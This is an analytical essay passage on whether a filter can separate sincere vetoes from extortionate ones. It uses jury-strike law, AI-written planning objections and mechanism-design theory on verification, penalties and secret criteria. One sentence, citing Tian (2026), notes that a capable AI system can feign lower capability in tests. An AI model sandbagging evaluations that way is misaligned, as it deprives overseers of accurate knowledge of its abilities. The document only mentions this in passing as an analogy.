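The Supreme Court responded by looking harder at prosecutors' conduct. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), it compared the Black prospective jurors whom prosecutors had struck with the white ones they had accepted. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman because she was divorced, but accepted three divorced white women, his reason looks false. Courts have since made similar comparisons when the stated reason was age or marital status (*Foster*), work obligations, or knowing the witnesses.

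Screening objections by their stated reasons can work. In *State v. Clegg* (2022), a North Carolina prosecutor had struck two Black women from the jury in an armed robbery trial. He said one had answered "I suppose" when asked whether she could be fair, but the record showed that she had been asked whether she could focus. He said the other had worked at a psychiatric hospital, but he had asked no other juror about work in mental health. He also objected to both women's body language and said they had failed to look at him. The state's Supreme Court treated the shifting and misdescribed reasons as evidence of pretext. It also held that a judge can't rely on a juror's supposed demeanour without finding that the juror behaved that way.

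Lawyers can also adapt to comparisons by giving more reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his *Miller-El* dissent that a white juror is comparable only if all of the prosecutor's reasons apply to him. The majority rejected this, but a North Carolina trial court in *State v. Hobbs* (2023) similarly compared "whole jurors" instead of single factors.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a prosecutor has accepted ten white jurors, and each reason he might give applies to 30% of such people, independently of the others. If he gives one reason, the chance that it also applies to at least one of the ten is

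1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

so the comparison will almost certainly expose him. If he gives four reasons and the judge looks for a white juror who matches all of them, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.3⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 8%

The prosecutor can escape the screen by giving more reasons, even if they are no better. A filter that compares a person's veto with their earlier vetoes would have the same weakness if it let them list unlimited grounds.

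### Dropping the question of motive

Several states no longer require judges to find that a lawyer meant to discriminate when striking a juror. Washington was the first, with General Rule 37, a court rule that took effect in 2018. Under this rule, a judge refuses the strike if an objective observer who knows that bias can be unconscious could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it.

The rule also lists reasons that judges should presume invalid because lawyers have so often used them to exclude minority jurors. These reasons include distrusting the police and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. A lawyer who cites a juror's demeanour has to raise it promptly, so that the judge or the other side can confirm it.

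California's legislature passed a similar law in 2020, and New Jersey's courts adopted a rule in 2022 that also requires no proof of intent. In findings attached to the California law, which New Jersey Courts reprint, legislators wrote that a test doesn't work if it demands proof of deliberate bias, and that lawyers' usual explanations often rest on stereotypes about the people they exclude. These findings concern the old procedure, so they aren't evidence that the new one works.

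Still, the change removes much of what made *Batson* easy to evade. New York's guidelines included acceptable reasons, so a lawyer could recite one. California lists only reasons that are presumed invalid. A lawyer can give a reason that isn't on the list, but the strike still fails if it looks racial to a reasonable observer. The judge also doesn't have to accuse the lawyer of lying, which is probably hard when she may soon see him in court again.

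Some honest lawyers lose strikes as a result. A prosecutor who never thought about race, and worried only that a juror distrusted the police, may have to accept that juror. In jury selection this harm seems small, because the lawyer loses only a preference, and a judge can still remove a juror who cannot be fair by granting a separate challenge for cause.

Vetoes over a superintelligence would command a much higher price. An equivalent rule would disallow a veto if a reasonable observer could see it as an attempt to get paid. The woman with the kitchen window and the owner of the ransom strip both own land that a developer needs, so they may look the same to an observer. If the rule wrongly disallows the woman's veto, she loses the protection it was supposed to give her.

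Other judges preferred to limit the power itself. In 2002 a Missouri judge suggested giving each side one or two strikes instead of nine, since a lawyer with so few can't do much damage whatever his motives. Arizona went further and abolished peremptory challenges in 2022. These remedies don't depend on anyone's stated reasons, so lawyers can't get around them by rehearsing acceptable ones. Courts can adopt them because a trial can do without peremptory challenges, but a proposal built on individual vetoes can't drop the veto so easily.

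### Objections to new building in England

In England, the criteria for screening objections to planning applications are public. Local people may object to proposed housing, but their objections count only if they concern "material considerations", which are matters relevant to planning, such as traffic, design and the effect on neighbours' amenity. The effect on the value of a neighbour's house does not count, so a neighbour who mostly fears that his house will lose value has good reason to write about traffic instead.

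Until recently, according to the Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*, a credible objection to a large scheme usually meant hiring a consultant, which could cost thousands of pounds. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, reports that a service called Objector appeared at the end of 2025 and sells policy-based objections for £45. Out-Law News' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* reports that the software analyses the planning application and ranks the possible objections by impact. If it finds valid grounds, the customer can buy a kit with letters, reports, a video and speeches.

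Ranking by impact means starting from what will pass instead of what bothers the customer. A general chatbot can do the same without anyone intending it. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who objected to 160 new homes and accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot had first turned the resident's own worries into a letter and linked them to planning policy. When the resident asked whether there was anything else to add, ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development, none of which seems to have concerned the resident before.

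This is only one conversation, and Longwall chose it because it was embarrassing, but it shows how a sincere objector can end up giving insincere reasons. Although the resident did oppose the homes, an officer reading the letter could not have told which of its grounds came from local knowledge, which is the main reason for consulting residents.

The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, published on the Local Government Association's website, now provides instructions for AI systems that help people write planning objections. Councils had complained of overlong letters that cited invented policies and court cases. Under the guidelines, a chatbot should use only verifiable sources and stick to material considerations. It should leave out property values and party politics, keep an objection to a planning application to 800–1,000 words,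 and arrange it under five suggested headings.

These instructions are sensible for producing letters that officers can use, but they would be very bad for testing sincerity. A chatbot that follows them will drop a resident's complaint about house prices and help her find something about traffic instead. Her letter will also have the same headings and roughly the same length as everybody else's. The guidelines forbid chatbots to encourage vexatious or bad-faith objections, but a user acting in bad faith doesn't have to mention it.

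### What councils have seen so far

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester in 2025. Longwall mentions an application in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, apparently all written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement.

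The number of objections shouldn't matter in principle, because planning officers give a point the same weight however many people raise it. But elected councillors often make the decision, and Duck warns that many objections can influence them even when the arguments are weak or repetitive.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for this kind of surge in twelve countries. They started with 2,288 government services and kept a case only if officials or a reputable source attributed a change in submissions to AI. That left 84 cases, among them consultations on English local plans, which set out where building may happen. In 87% of the cases, the change came from people using AI to write official-sounding text with little effort while doing the rest by hand. Submissions had become more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous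 in 60%.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far, and find that most of the users were ordinary people acting in good faith. Their method can't show that AI caused any of the surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed. It also favours cases that officials noticed, and they are more likely to notice a strange 40-page letter than a short, ordinary one.

One case, from the Netherlands, is closer to extortion. Homeowners there can object to the official valuation of their property, and intermediary firms had been collecting fees for handling the objections. The government changed the law so that firms could no longer collect fees on certain types of request, but it did not restrict the reasons homeowners could give. American courts have had a related problem with people who object to class-action settlements in order to be paid to drop their objections.

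An objection to a planning application is weaker than a veto. A council can approve the houses despite 1,588 letters of objection, so one dishonest letter can't block them, and its author could get little money for withdrawing it. If each letter could stop the scheme, writing one would be far more profitable, and officers could not simply disregard a bad one.

The other big difference from extortion is that a large share of the coached objectors are sincere. Quartermain, in *Are we consulting with people?*, points out that planning is full of jargon and seems designed for specialists, so AI may give some residents the confidence to take part for the first time. A £45 letter may say what its buyer would have said if she had known how. This makes the problem with the filter worse, because officers can't throw out coached letters without silencing people like her.

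### What a well-written letter is still worth

A good letter used to show at least that its writer cared enough to spend time on it. In a study of Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert carefully measured how that kind of evidence disappears. They used an AI model to score job proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the advertised job. They also used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent reading the advertisement and writing the reply.

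Before ChatGPT, proposals scored 5.2 on average, and those that took longer to write scored higher, even among proposals by the same person. By the spring and summer of 2024, the average had risen to 7.5. But among proposals written with the site's own AI button, those that looked most attentive tended to come from workers who had spent the least time on them.

Employers adjusted only partly. The value they put on extra tailoring fell from $26 to about $15, or about $11 once Galdin and Silbert accounted for use of the AI button. Employers were therefore still giving weight to tailoring after it had stopped predicting who would finish the job.

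Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs than before and the least able fifth got 14% more, though nobody observed these changes on the site itself. In the model, the most able workers lose jobs partly because they tend to charge more and, without a believable proposal, cannot show that they are worth the higher price.

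Planning officers are less able than these employers to tell when letters have become unreliable. An employer eventually finds out whether the work got done, but nobody ever finds out whether a resident truly cared about flood risk. If planning letters are no longer good evidence of concern, councils could go on trusting them for years without noticing. The operators of a filter for vetoes could make the same mistake with the reasons veto-holders give.

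### How the authorities are responding

Some councils now use AI to analyse consultation responses that may themselves have been written by AI. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the ministry responsible for planning in England, describes PlanAI, a tool that summarises these responses. In the first trial it cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and five more authorities then saw efficiency gains of around 90%.

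Those figures cover only one part of the work. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and get usable results. In Greenwich, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies. More importantly for screening, PlanAI reports all the responses impartially and doesn't weigh them, so it makes many coached letters quicker to read but doesn't show which are sincere.

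The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* instead requires people to declare when they have used AI to prepare evidence for planning appeals and similar cases. According to Longwall, they must also take responsibility for the accuracy of the content. This may well reduce citations of invented court cases. But a dishonest resident can truthfully declare that they used ChatGPT, just as an honest one can, or simply not mention it.

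In Schmitz and colleagues' cases, authorities in Germany and Japan were less selective. They dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. This seems to have dealt with the volume, but it probably also excluded some sincere people, because someone who copies a template may still mean what it says.

According to Peters, English councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain their concerns out loud. A word limit would stop the 160-page reports, but a chatbot can write a short letter as easily as a long one. A conversation is a better test because an officer could ask the resident where the water collects when it rains. But it would also take up the resident's afternoon, and the people who find that hardest may be those who could never have objected without a chatbot's help.

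## When can any filter separate honest vetoes from extortionate ones?

No filter can separate honest vetoes from extortionate ones if veto-holders can say anything without penalty and all want their vetoes to pass. Under any filter, each possible statement has some chance of passing. The woman with the kitchen window picks the statement with the best chance. The owner of the ransom strip can make all the same statements, so her veto is just as likely to pass.

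When every veto-holder can pass for any other and all want the same verdict, no criteria can separate the honest from the extortionate. This is called pooling. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, call sorting people under these conditions "hopeless". Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, reach a similar result for someone who must pick one of N projects on the advice of an expert who has her own favourites and can lie freely. If the projects look alike beforehand, any rule has a 1/N chance of picking the best one, the same as choosing at random.

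A reviewer has to make lying harder or more burdensome than telling the truth. She can set a requirement that is harder for extortionists to meet than for sincere objectors, ask for claims that somebody can check, or punish people whose claims turn out to be false.

### Requirements that cost an extortionist more

The economist Michael Spence described how a requirement that takes effort to meet can reveal a hidden trait. In his 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people need less effort to earn a degree. If the gap in effort is large enough, only able people get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

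For a veto, let V be what stopping the action is worth to a sincere objector, and let G be what an extortionist expects to be paid. A requirement that costs them c(S) and c(E) respectively separates them when

c(S) ≤ V and c(E) > G

Suppose the woman with the kitchen window would lose £8,000 worth of enjoyment from her home, and the extortionist who owns the strip hopes for £20,000. If a requirement costs both women the same, any cost high enough to deter the extortionist will also deter the woman with the window. To deter only the extortionist, the requirement must cost her more than two and a half times as much as it costs the other woman.

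Paperwork doesn't separate honest vetoes from extortionate ones, because coaches and language models make it easy for extortionists to produce too. A promise to keep living in the house for ten years might work better. It would be a small burden for a resident who meant to stay anyway, and a large one for an owner who bought the land only to sell it. But it would also burden a sincere objector whose job is about to move to another city.

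### Claims that not everyone can make

In practice, people can't claim just anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone with large debts and no job can't imitate a wealthy person with a secure career. Similarly, a person without asthma would struggle to produce ten years of prescriptions for it. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied this kind of setting, called partial verification, in which the claims a person can make depend on what is true of her.

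Write M(θ) for the set of claims that a person of type θ can make. Green and Laffont's nested range condition is

if θ′ ∈ M(θ), then M(θ′) ⊆ M(θ)

The condition is that anyone who can pass for another person can also make every claim that person could make. When it holds, so does the revelation principle, which means that incentive-compatible rules, under which each person does best by telling the truth, can achieve anything that other rules can. A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only incentive-compatible rules.

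When the condition fails, an honest rule may do worse than one that relies on lies. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three types that fits vetoes well. Suppose a new road would do Anna no harm, ruin Beth's sleep and make Carol seriously ill. Anna and Beth can each exaggerate by one step. Anna can fake a few bad nights, and Beth can use her real sleep problems to persuade a doctor that she is seriously ill. Anna has no medical history, so she can't pass for Carol. This breaks the condition, because Anna can pass for Beth but can't make every claim that Beth can.

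The designer wants Beth's and Carol's vetoes to count, but not Anna's. If the filter accepts lost sleep, Anna claims to have lost sleep and passes. If it accepts only serious illness, Anna fails, Carol passes, and Beth passes by exaggerating. The stricter filter produces the right result only because Beth lies. No filter that gives all three women a reason to be honest can produce that result.

Beth loses a veto she deserves if she is too scrupulous to exaggerate, and she also loses it if she exaggerates and the filter treats exaggeration as a sign of extortion. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the best rule when the revelation principle fails is NP-hard, even with only two verdicts and people who all prefer the same one. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

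Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem. Goel and Hann-Caruthers describe a technology firm whose hiring committee favours sociable candidates over good programmers. The firm can ask for certificates of programming skill, which the committee can hide but can't forge. Such evidence satisfies the nested range condition. With two candidates, the firm's best rule is a cut-off that always lets the committee choose one candidate but allows the other only if the certificates are good enough. A filter could likewise accept a veto once the documented harm passes some level, provided people can't forge the documents.

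A veto-holder who objects to a road because she has asthma can show medical records, but one who simply dislikes the road usually has no documents to prove it. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, discusses a similar asymmetry in tests of AI systems. A capable system can act as if it were less capable, but a weak one can't necessarily display a skill it lacks. With vetoes the asymmetry favours the extortionist, because someone who doesn't mind a road can easily act as if she did.

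Tian also distinguishes verification, which limits the claims people can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces new evidence. A reviewer verifies by asking for prescriptions and monitors by putting a noise meter in the lane. Monitoring helps people who have no documents, but the meter measures how loud the lorries are, not how much anyone minds them.

### Checking the claims that change the decision

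Checking costs money, so a reviewer has to decide which claims to check. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) works out the best rule for someone who must choose between a new policy and the status quo and can't pay the people involved. Each person has a stake in the policy, positive if she is for it and negative if she is against it. The chooser wants to adopt the policy when the stakes add up to more than zero, but only the people themselves know their stakes. The chooser can learn anyone's true stake by paying for a check.

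Under the best rule, each person either casts a plain vote with a fixed weight or claims a specific stake. A claim counts for the amount claimed minus the cost of checking it. The policy goes ahead if the weights in favour exceed the weights against. The chooser checks a claim only when it is decisive, meaning that the person gets her way and would not have got it with a plain vote. If the check exposes a lie, the chooser does the opposite of what the liar wanted.

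Suppose one person supports a road and another opposes it. Each has a stake that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and a check costs 2. Erlanson and Kleiner's formula for two people then gives a plain vote a weight of about 4.3. A specific claim counts for its size minus the cost of a check, so it adds weight only if it is above 6.3. The opponent says she would lose 9, which counts for 7, and the supporter says he would gain 8, which counts for 6, so the road is not built. With a plain vote the opponent would have lost by 6 to 4.3, so her claim is decisive and the chooser checks it. The supporter's claim doesn't need a check because he lost.

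Now suppose the opponent would really lose only 3. If she claims 9, the check shows that her claim is false and the road goes ahead, as it would have if she had simply voted, so she gains nothing by lying.

The discount reflects the chooser's loss from confirming the claim. If the opponent's claim changes the decision, the chooser must lose 2 to confirm it, so preventing a loss of 9 is worth only 7.

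Everyone with a stake below 6.3 should get the same weight, even though a loss of 1 is very different from a loss of 6, because this reduces how often the chooser must check larger claims. Suppose instead that weights followed small stakes exactly. The person with the smallest stake might get her way 30% of the time, and someone with a large stake 80% of the time. The person with the smallest stake would then be tempted to claim a large one, and the chooser would have to check large claims often enough to cancel the 50-point gain. If the chooser raises the lowest chance to 40%, the gain to cancel falls to 40 points. This saves money on every larger claim and rarely leads to a bad decision, because hardly anyone has exactly the smallest stake. The chooser therefore keeps raising the lowest chance until a whole group of people shares the same weight.

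In the two-person example, 63% of people belong to that group. If a check cost 1 instead of 2, the figure would be 45%. If it cost 5, no claim would be worth checking, and everybody would cast a plain vote.

Erlanson and Kleiner's rule weighs people against each other, so it doesn't give anyone an individual veto. Their advice to check only decisive claims still looks useful for vetoes, but they show how liars can defeat it together. In their example, three people have true stakes of −5, 2 and 2, and checks are free. The total is −1, so the policy should fail. If one supporter claims 6, his claim is decisive and the chooser catches him. But if both supporters claim 6, the policy would pass even if either one had cast a plain vote instead. Neither claim is decisive, so the chooser checks neither and the policy passes.

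With individual vetoes it takes even less effort. Two extortionists can veto the same action, and since either veto would block it alone, neither is decisive. A reviewer would have to check the vetoes one by one until one held up. For an action that nobody sincerely opposes, that means checking all of them, about 8,000 if one person in a million were malicious.

The chooser must also keep paying for checks even though, if the rule works, nobody lies and every check confirms an honest claim. The checks will look like a waste of money, but if she stops them, people will have a reason to lie again.

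### Facts and motives

Erlanson and Kleiner developed their model for private information based on "hard facts", as opposed to private preferences. In one of their examples, a chief executive hires consultants to check what board members say about an investment. In another, the European Commission reads companies' internal documents before deciding on a merger.

Malice is a motive, so a check of the facts can miss it. A reviewer can confirm that lorries will pass an objector's kitchen window, but not that she minds them or that she would still object if nobody could pay her. If the owner of a ransom strip has a kitchen window on the same lane, she can describe the lorries accurately and pass every check, and only direct access to her motives would expose her.

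Spoilants violate Erlanson and Kleiner's assumption that a person's support for a policy makes it look better to the chooser and that her opposition makes it look worse. A spoilant vetoes a cure because it would help people, so her opposition is, if anything, a good sign. When preferences conflict this strongly, the rule may need to change, for example by checking some people who cast only a plain vote.

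### When checks miss some lies

Erlanson and Kleiner also consider imperfect checks, which expose a lie with probability q and otherwise confirm whatever the person claimed. Repeating the check doesn't help. The discount on a claim then rises from the cost of a check to that cost divided by q, and the chooser has to check some claims that aren't decisive. If she checked only decisive claims, a liar would have nothing to lose, because if caught he would get the same outcome as if he had been honest, and if not he would win.

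Imperfect checks also limit how much influence any claim can have. Under a rule that keeps people honest,

highest chance of getting one's way ≤ lowest chance ÷ (1 − q)

where both chances are for people on the same side. In a symmetric vote, this limit makes no difference as long as checks catch more than half of lies, because even the people with the smallest stakes win at least half the time.

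The limit matters a great deal for a veto because a veto is supposed to work every time for someone who faces serious harm. If checks catch 70% of lies, anyone who fakes serious harm succeeds 30% of the time. To keep her honest, the filter would have to let her block the action at least 30% of the time when she admits that she hardly minds it, which would be unacceptable. A liar in this model risks only losing the decision, so a reliable veto needs a further penalty for lying.

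### What a penalty can do

Suppose an extortionist gains G if her veto passes, and pays a penalty F if the reviewer catches her. The reviewer audits a veto with probability p, and an audit detects extortion with probability q, so the chance of getting caught is pq. Extortion doesn't pay when

(1 − pq)G ≤ pqF

which is the same as

pq ≥ G/(G + F)

If G is 100 and F is 25, the right-hand side is 100/125, or 0.8. With a detection rate of 0.7, the reviewer can audit every veto and still fail to deter extortion. The extortionist wins 100 three times in ten and pays 25 seven times in ten, for an average profit of 12.5.

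If detection can't improve, the penalty has to rise to about 43. But audits also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose that an audit wrongly condemns a sincere objector with probability r, in which case she loses her veto and pays the penalty too. If stopping the action is worth V to her, she objects only when

(1 − pr)V ≥ prF

A larger F makes this harder to satisfy. The table assumes that the reviewer audits every veto, catches 70% of extortionists and wrongly condemns 10% of sincere objectors. The amounts are in thousands of pounds.

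| Penalty | Extortionist's average profit | Smallest loss worth objecting to |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 43 | about 0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | −40 | 11.1 |
| 500 | −320 | 55.6 |

The woman with the kitchen window stands to lose £8,000, so she would still object if the penalty were £43,000 but not if it were £100,000. An error rate of 10% is also optimistic, since the picture test for faked brain injuries wrongly flagged 27% of real patients. At that rate, even the £43,000 penalty would deter anyone with less than about £16,000 to lose from objecting.

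For a given level of deterrence, frequent audits with a moderate penalty burden honest people less than rare audits with a severe one, although rare audits save money. If the reviewer audits one veto in ten, the penalty that stops extortion rises to about £1.3 million. A sincere objector is then much less likely to face an audit, but an error would cost her so much that she should object only if she stands to lose more than £13,400, compared with £4,800 when the reviewer audits everyone. Most people would fear a ruinous fine more than these averages imply, so the real difference is probably larger.

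The calculation also assumes that the extortionist can pay. A fine of £43,000 or £1.3 million is little threat to someone with no savings, but a sincere objector who owns her home has a lot to lose. A spoilant may be willing to pay for the damage she does. If the extortionist's factual claims are all true, auditing them will reveal nothing to punish. Her q is then close to zero, and no penalty can make up for that.

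### Why honest people overclaim too

Even if a filter removed every extortionist, people would still have a reason to misstate their losses whenever an action needs everyone's consent and its supporters can pay for that consent. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that must compensate residents to build a polluting plant. Any resident can veto the plant, and only the residents know how much the pollution would hurt them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved more generally that when everyone must agree to a yes-or-no decision, under mild conditions, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

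Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, explains the difficulty using a simple version. Suppose each resident is equally likely to lose 0 or 1 from the plant, which brings in 0.6 per head. In a large town, the average loss will be close to 0.5, so the plant is almost certainly worth building.

If the firm offered everyone 0.6, anyone who would lose 1 would veto the plant, and with ten residents, the chance that nobody would veto it is 1 in 1,024. If it offered everyone 1, they would all accept, but it would pay 1 per head to earn 0.6. If it offered 1 only to residents who say they would lose 1, everyone would say so.

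A cleverer scheme has to reward honesty. A resident who would lose nothing will admit it only if she expects to get as much for the truth as she would for the lie, so the firm ends up paying her too. Let w(k) be the chance that exactly k of the n residents would lose 1, and let g(k) be the chance that the plant goes ahead when they do. With these numbers, Pesendorfer's condition for a workable scheme becomes

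Σ w(k) g(k) (0.6 − 2k/n) ≥ 0

The true loss per head, k/n, counts double because the firm also has to pay the residents who would lose nothing. In a large town k/n is close to one half, so the bracket is usually about −0.4. The sum is therefore negative unless the plant is built almost exclusively in the rare cases where unusually few people would be hurt.

| Residents | Chance that the plant is worth building | Highest possible chance that it goes ahead |
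|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

The plant can be blocked even if no resident is malicious. A resident who would lose nothing and holds out for payment is an extortionist, but the percentages in the table stay exactly the same if we add 5 to everyone's loss and 5 per head to what the plant brings in. Every resident then has a real loss of 5 or 6, and the plant brings in 5.6 per head. All the residents would object even if nobody could pay them, but some claim a loss of 6 when theirs is 5. A perfect test for sincere objections would pass every one of them, and the plant would still almost never get built.

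Even decent people might exaggerate their objections. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that residents who each hold a right to clean air will overstate how much they dislike pollution to get more compensation. In a large town, one person's exaggeration probably won't decide whether the plant gets built, so she can ask for the extra money without feeling that she is depriving anybody, but the plant fails because everybody reasons the same way.

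### When the result applies

The result holds only if everyone has a veto and each resident alone can know her own loss. The losses must be independent, so that knowing one resident's loss doesn't help predict another's. The compensation must come out of what the project brings in. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) states a closely related conflict for public goods, which benefit everyone at once. A rule that approves a project whenever its total benefit exceeds its cost can't always keep people honest while also leaving nobody worse off for taking part and covering its own costs.

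If the plant brought in 1.1 per head, the firm could pay everyone 1 and keep the remaining 0.1. A superintelligence might likewise create so much wealth that it could meet the highest plausible claim from everybody affected by a road. But this only works if claims have an upper limit. Intef, who thinks that a powerful AI must rebuild his temple, may not accept any amount of money instead.

Independence is the weakest of the conditions. In Pesendorfer's example, a plant emits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientific findings about the damage would affect everybody's opinion of the plant, so the residents' losses would tend to rise and fall together. Pesendorfer shows that almost any such link overturns the result in large towns, because the firm can use each resident's claim to judge the others.

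The method is to pay residents who claim a loss only if everyone else claims one too. A resident who would be hurt thinks this more likely than one who wouldn't, so the offer appeals more to her. But unanimous claims are rare, so the payment has to be very large. Suppose there are 100 residents and the share who would be hurt is equally likely to be anything from none to all. In Pesendorfer's cheapest scheme, if all 100 claimed to be hurt, each would receive about 18 times the largest possible loss, even though the plant would not be built. Someone who could coach the whole town to claim harm could profit greatly. Pesendorfer also considers schemes that never pay out more than the project earns, and finds that the plant still has some chance of being built in a large town. Correlated losses are therefore a real reason to hope that a filter can separate honest vetoes from extortionate ones,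 but mainly where harm comes from shared facts such as noise or smoke and people don't coordinate their claims.

Rob's firm knows how likely each level of loss is, but a superintelligence might not, and a recent result for that case points the other way. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a firm that sells a public good to people who can each refuse to pay. The firm doesn't trust any estimate of how much they value the good, so it chooses the scheme that does best in the worst case, then in the next worst, and so on. Kambhampati proves that exactly one scheme does this, and that under it, as the group grows, the good has a non-negligible chance of being produced only if nearly everyone values it highly.

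The chance that the good is produced falls exponentially. Suppose the good costs 0.5 per head, and each person values it at either 1 or 0. If 90 people out of 100 value it at 1, it is clearly worth producing, but by Kambhampati's bound the chance that the firm produces it is at most about 0.1%. When so many people want the good, each knows that her own answer won't change the decision, so she has no reason to admit she would pay more. The firm responds by producing less often, which makes it riskier for people to understate their values.

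This result is about a profit-seeking firm, and a superintelligence acting for everyone's benefit need not behave like one. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem is the more serious obstacle for vetoes because it doesn't depend on what the designer wants. Kambhampati adds that a designer who plans cautiously instead of estimating people's losses doesn't necessarily escape the problem.

Neeman proposes weakening the right itself. Residents who can block any pollution overstate their losses, while residents who must pay the firm to stop polluting understate them so that their neighbours will pay instead. Neeman therefore gives the firm the right to pollute up to some level and gives each resident the right to block anything above it. Residents then have reasons both to overstate and to understate their losses, and at a well-chosen level these can balance closely enough for honest bargaining to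 succeed. Neeman finds that in some cases no level is quite enough, and an arbitrator has to force people into the agreement, though only slightly against their interests.

For an individual veto, this would let the superintelligence impose a certain amount of harm on people without their consent. The woman with the kitchen window could refuse a motorway, but she would have to put up with a few lorries.

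## Does keeping the criteria secret help?

Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a malicious veto-holder to fake a sincere objection, but it also makes it harder for a sincere veto-holder to know what to show. Which effect is larger depends mostly on which kind of veto-holder is better at guessing the criteria.

The case for secrecy is that an extortionist can't tailor her file to criteria she doesn't know. The owner of the ransom strip pays £3,000 for a file because she expects £20,000 if her veto passes, so secrecy would deter her if it cut the file's chance of passing below 15%. Companies reason the same way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, mention that the firm behind the FICO credit score keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder, and that Google keeps changing its secret search ranking. The Colombian poverty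 scores and the Kenyan phone experiment seem to support this reasoning, since in both cases the rule worked less well once people knew it.

These cases make publishing criteria look a little worse than it is, because the rules people learned weren't built to withstand gaming. A designer who expects gaming should compare publishing a robust rule with keeping that same rule secret.

### The price of opacity

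Ghalme and colleagues make that comparison. In their model, a decision-maker picks a rule f that allows for gaming and then hides it. Each person sees a number of past cases with their verdicts, uses them to form a guess f̂, and changes her features to satisfy the guess. The decision-maker optimistically assumes that people will behave as if they knew f. The price of opacity is

(error rate when people respond to f̂) − (error rate when people respond to f)

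so a positive price means that hiding the rule causes extra mistakes.

When the threshold is secret, a small error in guessing it can make many sincere objectors fail. Imagine a filter that gives vetoes points for evidence of harm. Anyone with a real grievance starts with at least 10 points, and anybody can add up to 2 more by gathering or inventing evidence, so the filter demands 12. If the threshold is public, all the sincere objectors can reach it, while an extortionist who starts at 9.9 can reach only 11.9. If it is secret and people guess 11.9, sincere objectors who start below 11.9 stop there, and those who start just above it add nothing. Everyone who started between 10 and 12 fails, although the guess was less than 1% too low. Guessing 12.1 would do far less damage, because only people who start below 10.1 would give up. A careful objector would therefore aim high, but she doesn't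 know how high, and extra evidence takes effort.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive whenever

share of people whose verdict secrecy changes > 2 × error rate of the published rule

Keeping the criteria secret can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes. If the published rule gives the wrong verdict for 5% of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 12%, then secrecy corrects the verdict for at most 5% of people and introduces a new mistake for at least 7%.

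The researchers also tested the idea on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when simulated borrowers saw few past cases, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few cases to learn from, roughly half of the deserving borrowers who would have passed under the published rule failed. One simulated borrower would have got her loan if she had left her application alone, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she changed it and was refused too. These results rest on simulated responses to real loan data, and the researchers used Prosper's own risk scores, rather than repayments, to determine which decisions were right.

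In this model, keeping the criteria secret can only change a verdict from pass to fail. Fewer undeserving people pass, but every new mistake is the rejection of someone deserving. A designer who cared only about malicious vetoes would therefore choose secrecy, but it would have to work extremely well, since one malicious veto is enough to block an action.

Secrecy can also reduce total mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues found that in one artificial population, a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, secret criteria led to clearly fewer mistakes than published ones, however many cases people saw.

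### Following last year's rule

If a hidden rule changes over time, people may keep trying to satisfy the old one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and may change the rule after each person. People know all the past rules but not the current one, much as university applicants may know last year's cut-off scores. They estimate the current rule by averaging the old ones, and each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Over a long history these weights add up to

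1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 in this case, and roughly measures how many past rules people are still going by. Shao and colleagues prove that in some situations, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about this number.

For example, a filter might accept noise diaries from people who live beside proposed roads. Coaches start writing diaries for their clients, so the filter switches to noise-meter readings. If it announces the change, the next sincere objector brings a reading. Otherwise she brings a diary, because nearly all the rules she knows about allowed diaries. With γ at 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one only after seven people have been screened, so seven sincere objectors could lose vetoes they deserved. With γ at 0.99, the number is 69.

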